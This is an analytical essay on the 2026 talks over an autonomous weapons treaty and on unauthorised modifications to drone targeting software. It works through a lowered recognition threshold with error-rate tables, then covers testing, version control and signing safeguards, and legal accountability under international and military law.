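Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide in November whether to turn this text into a treaty. The idea had considerable support. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, and the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee suggested 30 days over two years.

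The conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate narrowed during the last night. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the wording of the outcome matches other accounts.

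The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write it. JURIST reports that governments will wait until it is drafted to decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

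Leaving the text's legal force undecided may affect how it is drafted. Governments can more easily accept detailed wording on tests and training if they expect it to remain voluntary, but have a reason to weaken each clause now if they think it may become binding. A similar problem arose with the September text, when the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties.

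### Is existing law enough?

States that prefer existing law argue that it already covers every weapon. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a computer picks the target, and a new treaty that repeated this rule in different words might create doubt about the original. Türkiye also insisted that references to human control must not imply constant direct control, which would rule out many defensive weapons. At the November conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Governments can revise voluntary practice quickly, whereas a treaty clause about testing image recognition, agreed in 2028 and ratified over the following decade, could be out of date before most armed forces apply it.

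Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules assume a person assesses the target. A state left to decide how these rules apply to a weapon that strikes hours after launch may choose the interpretation that suits its own drones. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Voluntary norms are also weakest when an army is losing, which is when its commanders are most tempted to let a weapon search a larger area for longer.

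The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that all 98 firmly support a treaty. JURIST describes the same 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so there may be fewer firm supporters. Their number would probably still be large, but it would not include Russia or the United States. A treaty without them could still bind its members, as the ban on anti-personnel mines does, but it would leave two of the most important military powers unrestricted.

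The two sides agree more on what a careful commander should do than on who may require it. Both accept testing, training, a responsible chain of command and some form of human control. On substance, they differ mainly on whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people and whether to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature.

### What each outcome would change for a commander

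Suppose a commander is considering three targets for an autonomous drone. Under existing law, whether the drone may attack each one depends on the commander's judgement of the circumstances. A treaty with the ICRC's two additions would rule out two of the targets.

| Planned target | Existing law | Treaty with the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in open country | Lawful if the commander can foresee and limit the effects | The same, with set limits on area, time and scale |
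| Civilian-type lorries carrying soldiers | Lawful if the drone will strike only while the army is using them | Forbidden |
| Soldiers on foot | Lawful if the drone will spare the wounded and those surrendering | Forbidden |

A ban would be easier to teach and to apply under pressure, because a commander would not need to know a weapon's error rate to know that a target is off limits. But it would also forbid some attacks that would otherwise be lawful and harm no civilians. If the enemy had not joined the treaty, its autonomous drones might still attack soldiers on foot. Troops could find that hard to accept, particularly if their side has too few operators for weapons that need a person to choose each target.

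A treaty might change little on the day a commander launches an autonomous weapon against tanks in open country. The commander would still have to estimate the traffic, compare the place with the tested conditions and set a boundary. The treaty would change more beforehand if it obliged the state to test the weapon in realistic surroundings and train the commander to use the results. A commander who lacked those results could then cite the state's unmet duty instead of asking the programme office for a favour.

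A voluntary framework could have the same effect in a country that copies it into military orders, but signing it without issuing orders would change nothing for commanders. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has prepared scenarios in which autonomous weapons are used on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for each, and held workshops on them for delegates in 2026. Staff colleges could use such material now, without waiting for a treaty.

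Coalitions have a more immediate reason to agree. If a British headquarters directs an American drone, its staff need the American test results in terms they understand, including the test conditions and the software version. Allies could agree on a common format for this information themselves, whatever the expert group produces by 2028.

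## Which changes put a weapon outside what was tested and approved?

Knowing which software version the testers used helps a coalition's staff only if the drone still runs that version with the same settings. By the time the drone reaches a launch site, its maker may have sent an update, a depot may have fitted a different camera, and a technician may have adjusted the recognition software to cope with a new decoy. The test results remain usable after some changes but become badly misleading after others.

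### What changes and who changes it

The examples in this table concern a drone that searches a road for troop carriers.

| What changes | Example | Knowledge that may be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A depot fits a cheaper camera | How far away the drone can recognise a vehicle |
| Ordinary software | An update lets the drone keep searching after it loses its link | Which modes it has and when the crew can stop it |
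| Trained model | Engineers retrain the recogniser on new images | All the error rates |
| Target list | A unit adds fuel lorries | Which civilian vehicles resemble a target |
| Threshold | A technician lowers the score at which the drone flags a vehicle | The balance between missed targets and wrong flags |
| Area and time limits | An operator extends the search from 20 to 40 minutes | How many civilian vehicles the drone will encounter |

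Extending the search weakens the test evidence least, because the recogniser keeps its measured error rates and the crew can redo the estimate with twice the traffic. Retraining the model weakens it most, because even if the average error rate improves, the new version may make errors on vehicles that the old one handled well.

The maker usually has the engineers and equipment to check a change, but may know little about the traffic where the drone will fly. A unit's technicians know the front much better, but can't run thousands of trials. Depots mostly replace parts, and when they replace a camera they may not realise that the recogniser was trained on images from the old one. An operator can change a setting minutes before launch, when nobody has time to check it.

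An enemy can also alter a weapon. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy lists cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure. Decoys and jamming don't change the weapon, but they can make its test results just as misleading.

### Unauthorised changes, approved updates, misuse and learning

An unauthorised modification is a change to a weapon's hardware, software, data or settings made without the approval that the rules for that weapon require. The size of the change doesn't matter, nor does the rank or employer of the person who makes it. For example, a manufacturer makes an unauthorised modification if it sends out an update without the government's approval, while a sergeant who replaces a radio under a colonel's written authority does not.

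Approval doesn't show how well a change was tested. An approved emergency update may have had almost no testing. A technician might also raise the recognition threshold without permission, so that the drone flags only the clearest matches. This may make the drone safer for civilians on that road, but it will now miss troop carriers that the commander's plan may depend on it finding.

Misuse involves an unmodified weapon. If a unit sends a drone approved for open desert into a town, inspecting the drone won't reveal the misuse, because every part and file still matches the test report. Some misuse comes close to modification. Just Security reports that Ukrainian operators selected the final targets in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, although the drones could identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras after losing the signal. If a drone can attack without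 an operator selecting the target, a crew that skips the selection turns it into an autonomous weapon without changing any code.

A weapon could also learn while in use. Officials would then have approved the learning method, but they could not have tested the versions it later produced. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would not allow weapons to expand their own targets, area or time limits without explicit human authorisation. A weapon that stayed within those limits could still become worse at telling a bus from a troop carrier. The bill was one of several Democratic proposals in June, and Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft mostly follows a different one.

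### A lower threshold on two roads

A recogniser scores how well each vehicle matches the target profile, and the drone flags any vehicle that scores above a threshold. With the recogniser from the testing example and the approved threshold, the drone flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones. Suppose a unit lowers the threshold because it is frustrated that its drones miss troop carriers. The drones now flag 99 per cent of military vehicles and 10 per cent of civilian ones. The civilian road again carries 10 military and 490 civilian vehicles, and the military road carries 40 military and 10 civilian vehicles.

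| | Civilian road, approved | Civilian road, lowered | Military road, approved | Military road, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 9.5 | 9.9 | 38 | 39.6 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 9.8 | 49 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Military share of flagged vehicles | 49% | 17% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Vehicles classified correctly | 97.9% | 90.2% | 95.6% | 97.2% |

On the civilian road, the system with the change finds an average of 0.4 more military vehicles and wrongly flags 39 more civilian ones. A drone that picked its target at random from the flagged vehicles would hit a civilian vehicle about five times in six, up from about one time in two.

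The unit might not notice the problem if it tests the new setting on the military road, where the drone finds more of the enemy and its overall accuracy rises. A technician could honestly report an improvement, and another crew could then take the same drone to the civilian road.

The operator's training still describes the old weapon, so the operator expects about 10 wrong flags among 490 civilian vehicles but would get 49. Worse, the crew may misread the flags. Suppose a drone on a scouting flight reports 59 flagged vehicles out of 500. Using the error rates from the course, a staff officer would estimate that the road holds about 53 military vehicles, when it holds only 10. The officer might recommend an attack because there appear to be many troops on the road.

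### The directive's clauses on modified weapons

Under the Department of Defense directive, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially from the original in any of five respects and so falls outside the earlier approval:

- its algorithms, such as a new recognition model
- its intended missions, such as defending a base instead of searching a road
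- the intended environment, such as a town instead of open desert
- the intended targets, such as fuel lorries instead of armoured vehicles
- the countermeasures that planners expect, such as false satellite signals instead of painted decoys.

Only the first of these necessarily involves a change inside the weapon. But the clause applies to modified versions and variants, so it may not cover a unit that takes the same drone into a town. Preventing that would then depend on the separate duty to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval.

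The stronger argument is that the lowered threshold is a substantial difference, because the drone now wrongly flags five times as many civilian vehicles and the directive exists to reduce unintended engagements. The unit could still argue that the algorithm is the same and only one number has changed, and the directive gives no figure that would settle the matter. If the original approval named a threshold or a maximum error rate, there would be little to argue about.

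Converting a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires senior review, unless the new weapon is exempt. This matters for units that build or adapt their own drones, because soldiers who add target-selection software to a remotely piloted drone have created an autonomous weapon, however cheap it is.

The directive also requires the heads of the combatant commands to ensure that nobody without specific approval modifies an exempt weapon, such as a ship's supervised gun, so that it operates outside its exemption.

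This bar does not cover a change that leaves the gun within its exemption, such as a looser definition of an incoming missile. The retesting clause does cover such a change, but it is meant to protect "critical safety features", which the directive does not define. A programme office might include the abort command and the search boundary among those features but leave out the recognition threshold.

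The directive requires designers to include anti-tamper mechanisms, which prevent or reveal interference with a weapon. These must be appropriate to the harm that could result from an unintended engagement or from interference by "unauthorized parties". The directive does not specify whether that phrase includes a unit's own technicians. A lock that stops an enemy who has captured a drone may not stop a soldier who has the password. The White House memorandum of June 2026 has a similar gap, because its ban on unapproved modifications is aimed at companies and adversaries.

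Anti-tamper design also conflicts with the requirement that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Designers therefore have to make the same software easy for some people to change and hard for others, and in a war the people who most urgently want a change may be locked out.

### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define when a modified weapon becomes new. The Red Cross has long held that states should review a weapon again if they modify it after an earlier review. A sensible test is whether the change could alter any of the reviewer's original answers. A new coat of paint could not alter them. A different warhead could change whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and the lowered threshold could change whether soldiers can direct the drone at a military objective where there is civilian traffic.

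The American rule on legal reviews is broader than the rule on senior reviews. The directive requires a legal review of an intended modification to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and it does not limit this requirement to substantial modifications. But lawyers can review only the changes that somebody reports, so they would miss a threshold that was lowered in secret.

Frequent updates make the word "substantial" hard to apply. Suppose engineers retrain a recogniser every night, and each version wrongly flags a tenth more civilian vehicles than the one before. The false-flag rate rises from 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent on the first night, which hardly anyone would call substantial. After 17 nights it passes 10 per cent, the rate with the lowered threshold. But the three senior officials and a lawyer could not review a new version every morning.

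Reviewers could instead approve a range and compare every version with the original rather than the previous one. If they set a ceiling of 2.5 per cent, the third nightly version would exceed it and engineers would have to stop. The ceiling also has to apply separately to important kinds of vehicle, because a version could keep the same average while flagging far more buses, which may carry 50 people each, and far fewer tractors.

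Schiff's bill would require continuous monitoring for changes to a weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing or legal review. This would help with gradual changes, but only if someone has decided beforehand how much change is too much.

### Why units want to change weapons themselves

Ukrainian technicians commonly adapt drones in workshops near the front, for example by changing radios or cameras when Russian jamming or tactics change. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. Most are still useless without a radio link. Ukraine's software has also changed as soldiers' needs have changed. Delta, its battlefield management system, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and later gained tools for keeping drones out of each other's way and for analysing video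 with AI.

This variety would be very hard to test thoroughly. If each of the 400 types existed in just five versions, it would take about six million trials without a failure to show that every version had a failure rate below one in 1,000. Much of that testing is unnecessary while a pilot chooses each target, but it would become important if the same workshops began to add software that chooses targets.

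There is a strong military case for local adaptation. Suppose the enemy repaints its troop carriers and the share that a drone recognises falls from 95 to 40 per cent. The drone is unmodified and still approved, but its test results no longer describe what it will do. A modified drone with a week of testing may be more predictable than the original. Soldiers at the front also see the problem first. If official approval takes months, some will modify the drone anyway without reporting it, so a quick approval process can leave commanders better informed than a slow one.

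The case is weaker for changes that put civilians at greater risk. A unit soon learns that its drones are missing troop carriers, because the carriers keep coming, but it may never learn that a drone hit a family's lorry. Crews who adjust a threshold based on what they can see will therefore tend to lower it.

American policy has moved towards faster local changes. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum signed by Hegseth, calls for a buying strategy that allows "24-hour modifications by frontline personnel". Colonels and Navy captains may authorise small drones for their units and buy, test and train with them, including drones that soldiers build from approved parts. They may not delegate this authority further. Most drones under 56 pounds no longer need to meet the services' airworthiness requirements. The memorandum also calls for software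 updates "within hours" and for daily data collection so engineers can retrain models every night.

The memorandum gives colonels narrower powers over autonomous small drones, which they may test only if the drones are non-lethal and the surroundings are controlled. It does not mention the autonomy directive, so the directive's rules on retesting and senior review still seem to apply. A colonel in a hurry might not realise this, because the memorandum also requires the services to change or delete internal policies that overregulate the testing and fielding of small drones.

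The fast route for software requires an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's authorisation. A security check looks for things like malicious code and exploitable weaknesses. It would probably pass the lowered threshold, which is an ordinary number in a settings file. The check would have to include recognition tests to catch the problem.

Other orders also favour speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's General Counsel. Recording the risks of delay is reasonable, since drones can kill troops while officials deliberate. But an official who must report every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful requests, unless someone also records the risks of approval.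 Vincent also reports that the mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes a promise to "operationalize adaptation".

The debate over a military "right to repair" is about who can get the information needed to fix equipment. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee backed giving troops and depots wider access to technical data. D'Urso (2026) reports in The Aviationist, an aviation news site, that supporters expect cheaper and quicker repairs, while manufacturers fear for their intellectual property. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and making contractors justify restrictions on technical data.

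A repair should return a weapon to its tested state and a modification changes that state, but in practice the two overlap. A soldier who replaces a drone's broken camera with the only one in stock has repaired the drone, but may also have changed the images its recogniser receives. Better access to technical data would make such accidental modifications less likely, because the soldier could look up which cameras the tests covered. It would also make deliberate modifications easier.

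### Safeguards and their limits

Version control means keeping a record of every version of a weapon's software, model and settings, and of which weapon has which version. Before launch, the console could compare the drone with the approved record and warn the crew of any difference. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires some of this record-keeping. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers remain accountable for the code. These rules would not reveal that a soldier had adjusted a threshold by hand, and a replacement camera would be missing from the record unless somebody entered it.

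With signed software, an authorised office attaches a digital signature to each release, and the weapon loads only files with a valid signature. This protects well against an enemy's altered file or an unofficial version from another unit. The signature shows where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that anyone tested it. It also doesn't protect the threshold if operators can edit it in a separate file. Armed forces could require signatures for settings too, but a unit cut off from headquarters might then be unable to make an urgent change.

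Logs can record who changed a setting, when and to what value. Schiff's bill would require records of both target selection and operators' actions. Logs mainly help after an attack, but they may also deter people who know an investigator can trace a change to them. They are much less useful if a whole crew shares one password.

Regression tests check whether a change has damaged something that used to work. The comparison on recorded scenes used to retrain crews can also serve as such a test. With 500 recorded civilian vehicles, a computer could show within minutes that the lowered threshold raises the number of wrong flags from about 10 to about 50. A quick field trial would be much less reliable. If a unit drove 30 civilian lorries past the drone, the new setting would wrongly flag three on average, but there is a 41 per cent chance that it would flag two or fewer and appear normal.

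A version made to defeat last week's decoy may do well on all the recorded scenes and still fail against this week's decoy. With nightly retraining, testers also need to withhold some scenes from the engineers, as they do in developmental testing.

Militaries could let units make some changes within set bounds. An operator might be allowed to shorten a search or shrink its area. A colonel could choose among several thresholds whose error rates testers have measured. Only senior officials could approve a new type of target or a new autonomous mode. The unit facing an armoured column would then be allowed to use the lower threshold on the military road, where its results are good, but not on the civilian road.

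Setting these bounds requires some care because it is not always obvious whether raising or lowering a setting is more cautious. A higher threshold makes a drone that searches roads safer for civilians. On a ship's gun, it would prevent some wrong shots but might also let through a missile that kills the crew.

Cost limits what designers can build into small drones. In July 2025 the Army was looking for companies that could make them for under $2,000 each, according to Breaking Defense. Tamper-resistant hardware that added $200 would take a tenth of that budget. Software checks at the launch console may be more realistic, because many drones can share one console.

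One office now has the power to impose such safeguards on many American drones. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives a single manager authority to set safety certification standards, oversee operational testing and, as far as the law allows, halt the fielding of any system. A common standard for signatures and version records would be easier to set through this manager than through separate agreements among the services. But the same manager has to buy and field drones quickly, and the memorandum calls speed of execution "paramount".

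Quick retraining, such as a short test after each change, can teach the crew how the changed weapon behaves. A crew that knew the error rates at the lowered threshold might well refuse to launch over the civilian road. But an instructor can retrain the crew only if the technician reports the change. The technician is less likely to do so if he or she expects punishment for every unapproved adjustment.

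## Who answers for harm after an unauthorised modification?

Suppose a technician secretly lowers a drone's recognition threshold, and a crew unaware of the change launches the drone over a road with civilian traffic. The drone destroys a lorry carrying a family. The technician did not launch the drone, and the commander who authorised the launch relied on a test report that the change had made out of date. The state may owe compensation, a court may try individuals, the army may discipline its soldiers, and surviving relatives may sue the maker. These proceedings require different proof of fault, so one can succeed where another fails.

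### What each form of accountability requires

A state answers to other states for breaches of international law, even if no one is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I (text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs) makes a state at war responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. Article 7 treats what soldiers do in their official capacity as acts of the state, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The state therefore cannot disown the technician's act by pointing to the army's ban on changing thresholds. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but a similar rule in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare binds it.

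A claimant must also show that the state broke an obligation. According to the Commission's commentary, as extracted by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the fact that someone ignored instructions may be relevant to that question. The state could argue that its commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake. The claimant could answer that the technician belongs to the same armed forces, so the state cannot rely on one soldier's ignorance of what another did. That answer seems especially strong if a routine check would have revealed the change.

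Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge before an individual is liable for an international crime. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". "Will" suggests near certainty, so awareness of a risk is probably not enough. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. A commander who sincerely believed that the error rates from before the modification still applied could rely on this defence.

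Under Additional Protocol I, acts such as making civilians the object of attack are grave breaches only if committed "wilfully". Lawyers often read that word to include recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not carelessness. The United States, Russia and China are not parties to the Rome Statute, so their soldiers would more likely face national courts than the International Criminal Court. National courts can also try lesser offences such as manslaughter.

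Commanders can be liable for ordering crimes and, as the ICRC explains, for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. The treaties describe the required knowledge differently. Article 86 of the Protocol covers superiors who knew of a breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or about to commit one. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a military commander who "should have known".

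The difference matters when the commander received no warning. In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected liability for negligence and required that the commander had information putting him on notice. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Rome Statute deliberately sets a broader test. Amnesty International argued in a legal submission that customary law imposes no active duty to seek information about crimes. On that reading, a commander who avoids asking about altered drones is less exposed to liability than one who asks. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test gives such a commander less protection.

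Command responsibility also requires a wrongful act by a human subordinate, which a drone is not. If the technician only wanted to find more troop carriers and committed no crime, a court cannot hold the commander responsible under Article 28, however careless the commander was. Article 86 is somewhat wider, because it refers to breaches and covers disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility.

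Military discipline is easier to apply. Each country defines its own offences, and an army can punish a soldier for breaking a rule on modifications without proving that the soldier foresaw a death. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty through neglect. But the penalties are usually milder, and a reprimand may seem inadequate when a family has been killed.

The maker's liability usually depends on the product. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people normally hold the operator of a simple machine responsible, and sometimes its manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. In many countries, someone suing over a defective product need not prove that the maker was careless. Weapons makers have more protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded contractors that follow reasonably precise, government-approved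 specifications and warn the government of dangers they know about. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected claims by relatives of people killed on Flight 655 against both the government and companies that built the Aegis system.

### How a secret change weakens the case against the user

The argument that unauthorised modifications undermine accountability has three premises:

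1. Blame depends on what a person knew or should have foreseen.
2. Tests and training give users that foresight.
3. An undisclosed change makes the tests and training misleading.

It follows that the user's fault is harder to prove after such a change.

Blame depends on knowledge or foresight in criminal law and most disciplinary cases. But a state is responsible for its soldiers' acts whatever their commander foresaw, and a claim over a defective product may not require foresight either. The argument therefore applies to individual fault more than to accountability as a whole.

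Commanders can also foresee harm from what they learn outside tests and training. A commander may have heard that technicians often adjust drones, or seen footage of strikes on the wrong vehicles. If a crew expects ten troop carriers on a road, based on intelligence, and a scouting drone flags 59 vehicles, the crew should ask why, even if nobody has told them about a new setting. A court could find them careless if they don't ask.

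An undisclosed change misleads users only if it affects the weapon's behaviour in the conditions they face. The lowered threshold, for example, matters much less on the military road than on the civilian one. The crew's ignorance is also a weaker excuse if the console could have compared the drone with its approved settings and nobody ran the check.

The argument is sound within these limits, but it leaves out the technician who made the change. A clear ban makes the technician easier to blame, because a disciplinary board has to establish only that the technician knew the rule and broke it. Without a ban, the technician could claim to have used professional judgement. The ban helps much less with a war-crimes charge, because breaking the rule does not prove that the technician foresaw any deaths. Punishing the technician would not clear the state, since Article 25 of the treaty, as reproduced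 in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, does not affect the responsibility of states.

### Five ways a weapon might change

A technician who secretly alters a drone is the obvious person to discipline. Suppose the technician had run the new setting on recorded scenes and seen it flag 50 civilian vehicles instead of 10. A prosecutor could then show that the technician knew of a danger, but the technician may not have known that the drone would fly over a civilian road. A national charge of negligent killing would fit these facts better than a war crime charge. A commander who had no sign of the change would probably not be criminally liable, but the state would still be responsible for the strike.

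A commander who knowingly tolerates technicians lowering thresholds is much easier to blame. If the commander then authorises a launch over a civilian road, a court can judge that decision without relying on command responsibility. The prosecution would still have to show what the commander knew about the effects. In Blaškić's case, the judges held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice".

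A report of an earlier wrong strike would be stronger evidence than a rumour about settings. In a ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a source of international criminal case law, judges accepted information that would at least alert a superior to the need for further inquiries. In the Čelebići case, according to another of its extracts, judges limited a superior's duty to measures within his "material possibility". A commander can normally ground the drones or order technicians to restore the approved setting, so this limit would rarely be an excuse.

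Tolerance also makes it harder to punish the technician, who can argue that nobody treated the written ban as a real rule. If an officer ordered the change, the Rome Statute excuses a subordinate who was legally bound to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, provided the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to alter one number in a settings file might well meet those conditions. The commander could say that he knew about the changes but not about the danger, and the army might punish nobody.

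An operator who lowers the threshold and then launches the drone knows that the weapon has changed and where it will fly. The operator's course also taught that a lower threshold flags more civilian vehicles as targets. Individual fault is probably easiest to prove in this case, although launching with an unmeasured error rate looks more like recklessness than an intention to kill civilians. The commander's liability would depend on whether the launch order specified the setting and whether procedures required a second person to check it.

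If a supplier sends an unapproved update, sending it is not normally an act of the state. It would be if the company were exercising governmental powers, or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The launch is still an act of the armed forces, and the state would have to explain why they used software it had not approved. Malik and colleagues, writing about cyber weapons, similarly argue that when a military command fields an autonomous system, attribution to the state does not depend on who or what carried out the action.

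The supplier could face a claim for breach of contract. It would also find the defence in *Boyle* harder to use, because the government had not approved the new version. Employees who thought they were fixing a fault would lack criminal intent. A contractor's technician working under military control might fall under Article 87 of the Protocol, which requires commanders to prevent and report breaches by "other persons under their control" as well as by soldiers.

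An enemy who alters a drone so that it attacks civilians acts with intent, which is missing in most of the other cases. The people responsible could be guilty of making civilians the object of attack, and their state would be responsible for their actions. The state that launched the drone might also be responsible if it had neglected feasible precautions. It could plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with the law. The International Law Commission excludes this defence if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if it had assumed the risk, so a state that left its update server unprotected would have a weak case.

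### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that there may be nobody to hold responsible even when the weapon has not been tampered with. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can be responsible for what learning machines do if their behaviour is impossible to predict, even in principle. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to lethal autonomous weapons in 2007. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) summarises this debate and presents a theorem that accountability is impossible under certain formally specified conditions. The theorem applies to a weapon only if its use meets those conditions.

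Better records and communication could usually have made the effects of a secret modification foreseeable, which they could not do for a weapon that was unpredictable in principle. In this case, a person chose to lower the threshold, and anyone who knew about it could have predicted more wrong flags. The technician knew about the setting and the commander knew about the road, but neither knew both.

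*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies to Sparrow that the commander is still open to moral blame, having chosen to activate the weapon, knowing that it would act autonomously and able to foresee that it might make errors. This is a good reason to hold commanders answerable for the decision to launch, but it does not settle how much blame they deserve for a secret change. Drivers know that brakes can fail, yet we judge a driver differently if a mechanic has secretly damaged the brakes. Similarly, a commander who accepted a 2 per cent rate of wrong flags did not knowingly accept a rate of 10 per cent.

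In Wood's comparison with combat dogs, a handler answers for the dog's mistakes because allowing for them is part of deciding to take off the muzzle. An autonomous weapon's handler who helps with repairs and retraining would know about approved changes and might notice some secret ones, but a technician could still alter a setting overnight without the handler knowing. It would then be unfair to blame the handler merely because the rules assigned them responsibility.

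Public anger could add to that unfairness. The philosopher John Danaher describes "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. After a strike on a family, an army might be tempted to satisfy that demand by blaming the most junior person named in the log. A fair investigation would also examine the officers who tolerated the changes and the officials who left the threshold unprotected.

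The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" as a way to provide accountability even when no individual is guilty. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), the reasoning is that harm from autonomous weapons needs a system of state responsibility because there may be no individual who acted with the required intent. Relatives of the people in the lorry would not have to find out which soldier changed the threshold. The state would also have a financial reason to control modifications, since it would pay compensation regardless of who made them.

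The main objection to war torts is that a rich state could pay and carry on as before. Compensation also would not by itself remove a commander who ignored warnings. The law of war already requires states to compensate for violations, but the ICRC reports that most writers and court decisions say the money is owed to the injured state rather than to individual victims. War torts would therefore add most if victims could bring their own claims before a court or commission that the state had to obey.

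Malik and colleagues propose a form of political accountability for autonomous cyber weapons. A government would have to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the officials who reviewed the weapon. Of the six national oversight systems Malik and colleagues examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today. If governments extended the idea to drones, investigators would have a dated record of the targets and foreseeable side effects that officials had considered, but the committee would not learn of a technician's later change.

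### What investigators would need

A single wrong strike is weak evidence that someone altered the drone. On the civilian road, about 51 per cent of the drone's strikes would hit civilian vehicles at the approved threshold and 83 per cent at the lowered one. If investigators initially put the chance that someone lowered the threshold at 10 per cent, one wrong strike should raise it only to about 15 per cent. Three wrong strikes out of three would raise it to about 33 per cent, assuming the strikes are independent.

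Investigators therefore need a copy, saved before launch, of the software, model and settings the weapon used, and the approved version to compare it with. They also need a record of each change and who made it, and the information the crew and commander had when they decided to launch.

Proving that someone lowered the threshold would not prove that the change caused this strike. At the lowered threshold the drone flags 49 civilian vehicles on average, but it would have flagged about ten of them at the approved threshold. Without more evidence, there is an 80 per cent chance that it flagged the lorry only because of the change. That might meet the civil standard of more likely than not, but it would leave too much doubt for a criminal conviction. If the drone transmitted its image of the lorry, investigators can check whether the lorry's score exceeded the approved threshold or only the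 lowered one.

Other evidence would depend on who made the change.

| Suspected cause | Evidence of who did what, and what they knew |
|---|---|
| Technician's secret change | Settings history tied to a personal login, the technician's own test results, the crew's pre-launch checks |
| Commander's tolerance | Messages about altered drones, reports of earlier wrong strikes, any orders that followed |
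| Operator's change | Console log from just before launch, the launch order, the operator's training record |
| Supplier's update | The company's release and test records, government approvals, the time of installation |
| Enemy tampering | Files without a valid signature, network records, the same alteration in other drones |

Swarms would be harder to investigate. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm may reach its decisions in ways so alien to people that reviewing an attack afterwards becomes more complicated. Investigators might need records from every drone, because one altered drone could have passed a false target to an unaltered one.

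A unit that tolerated unauthorised modifications has a reason to delete its logs, so copies should go automatically to an office outside the unit's chain of command. Under Article 28, commanders must also take reasonable measures to punish crimes or refer them for investigation. A commander who learns of a subordinate's crime only after the strike can therefore become liable by covering it up.

Victims and foreign governments may never see the evidence. Additional Protocol I created an international fact-finding commission, but the commission can investigate an alleged violation only if the states involved have accepted its authority. It may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to. About 70 states have accepted its authority in advance, but the ICRC notes that states have preferred UN inquiries, which publish reports, or special commissions.

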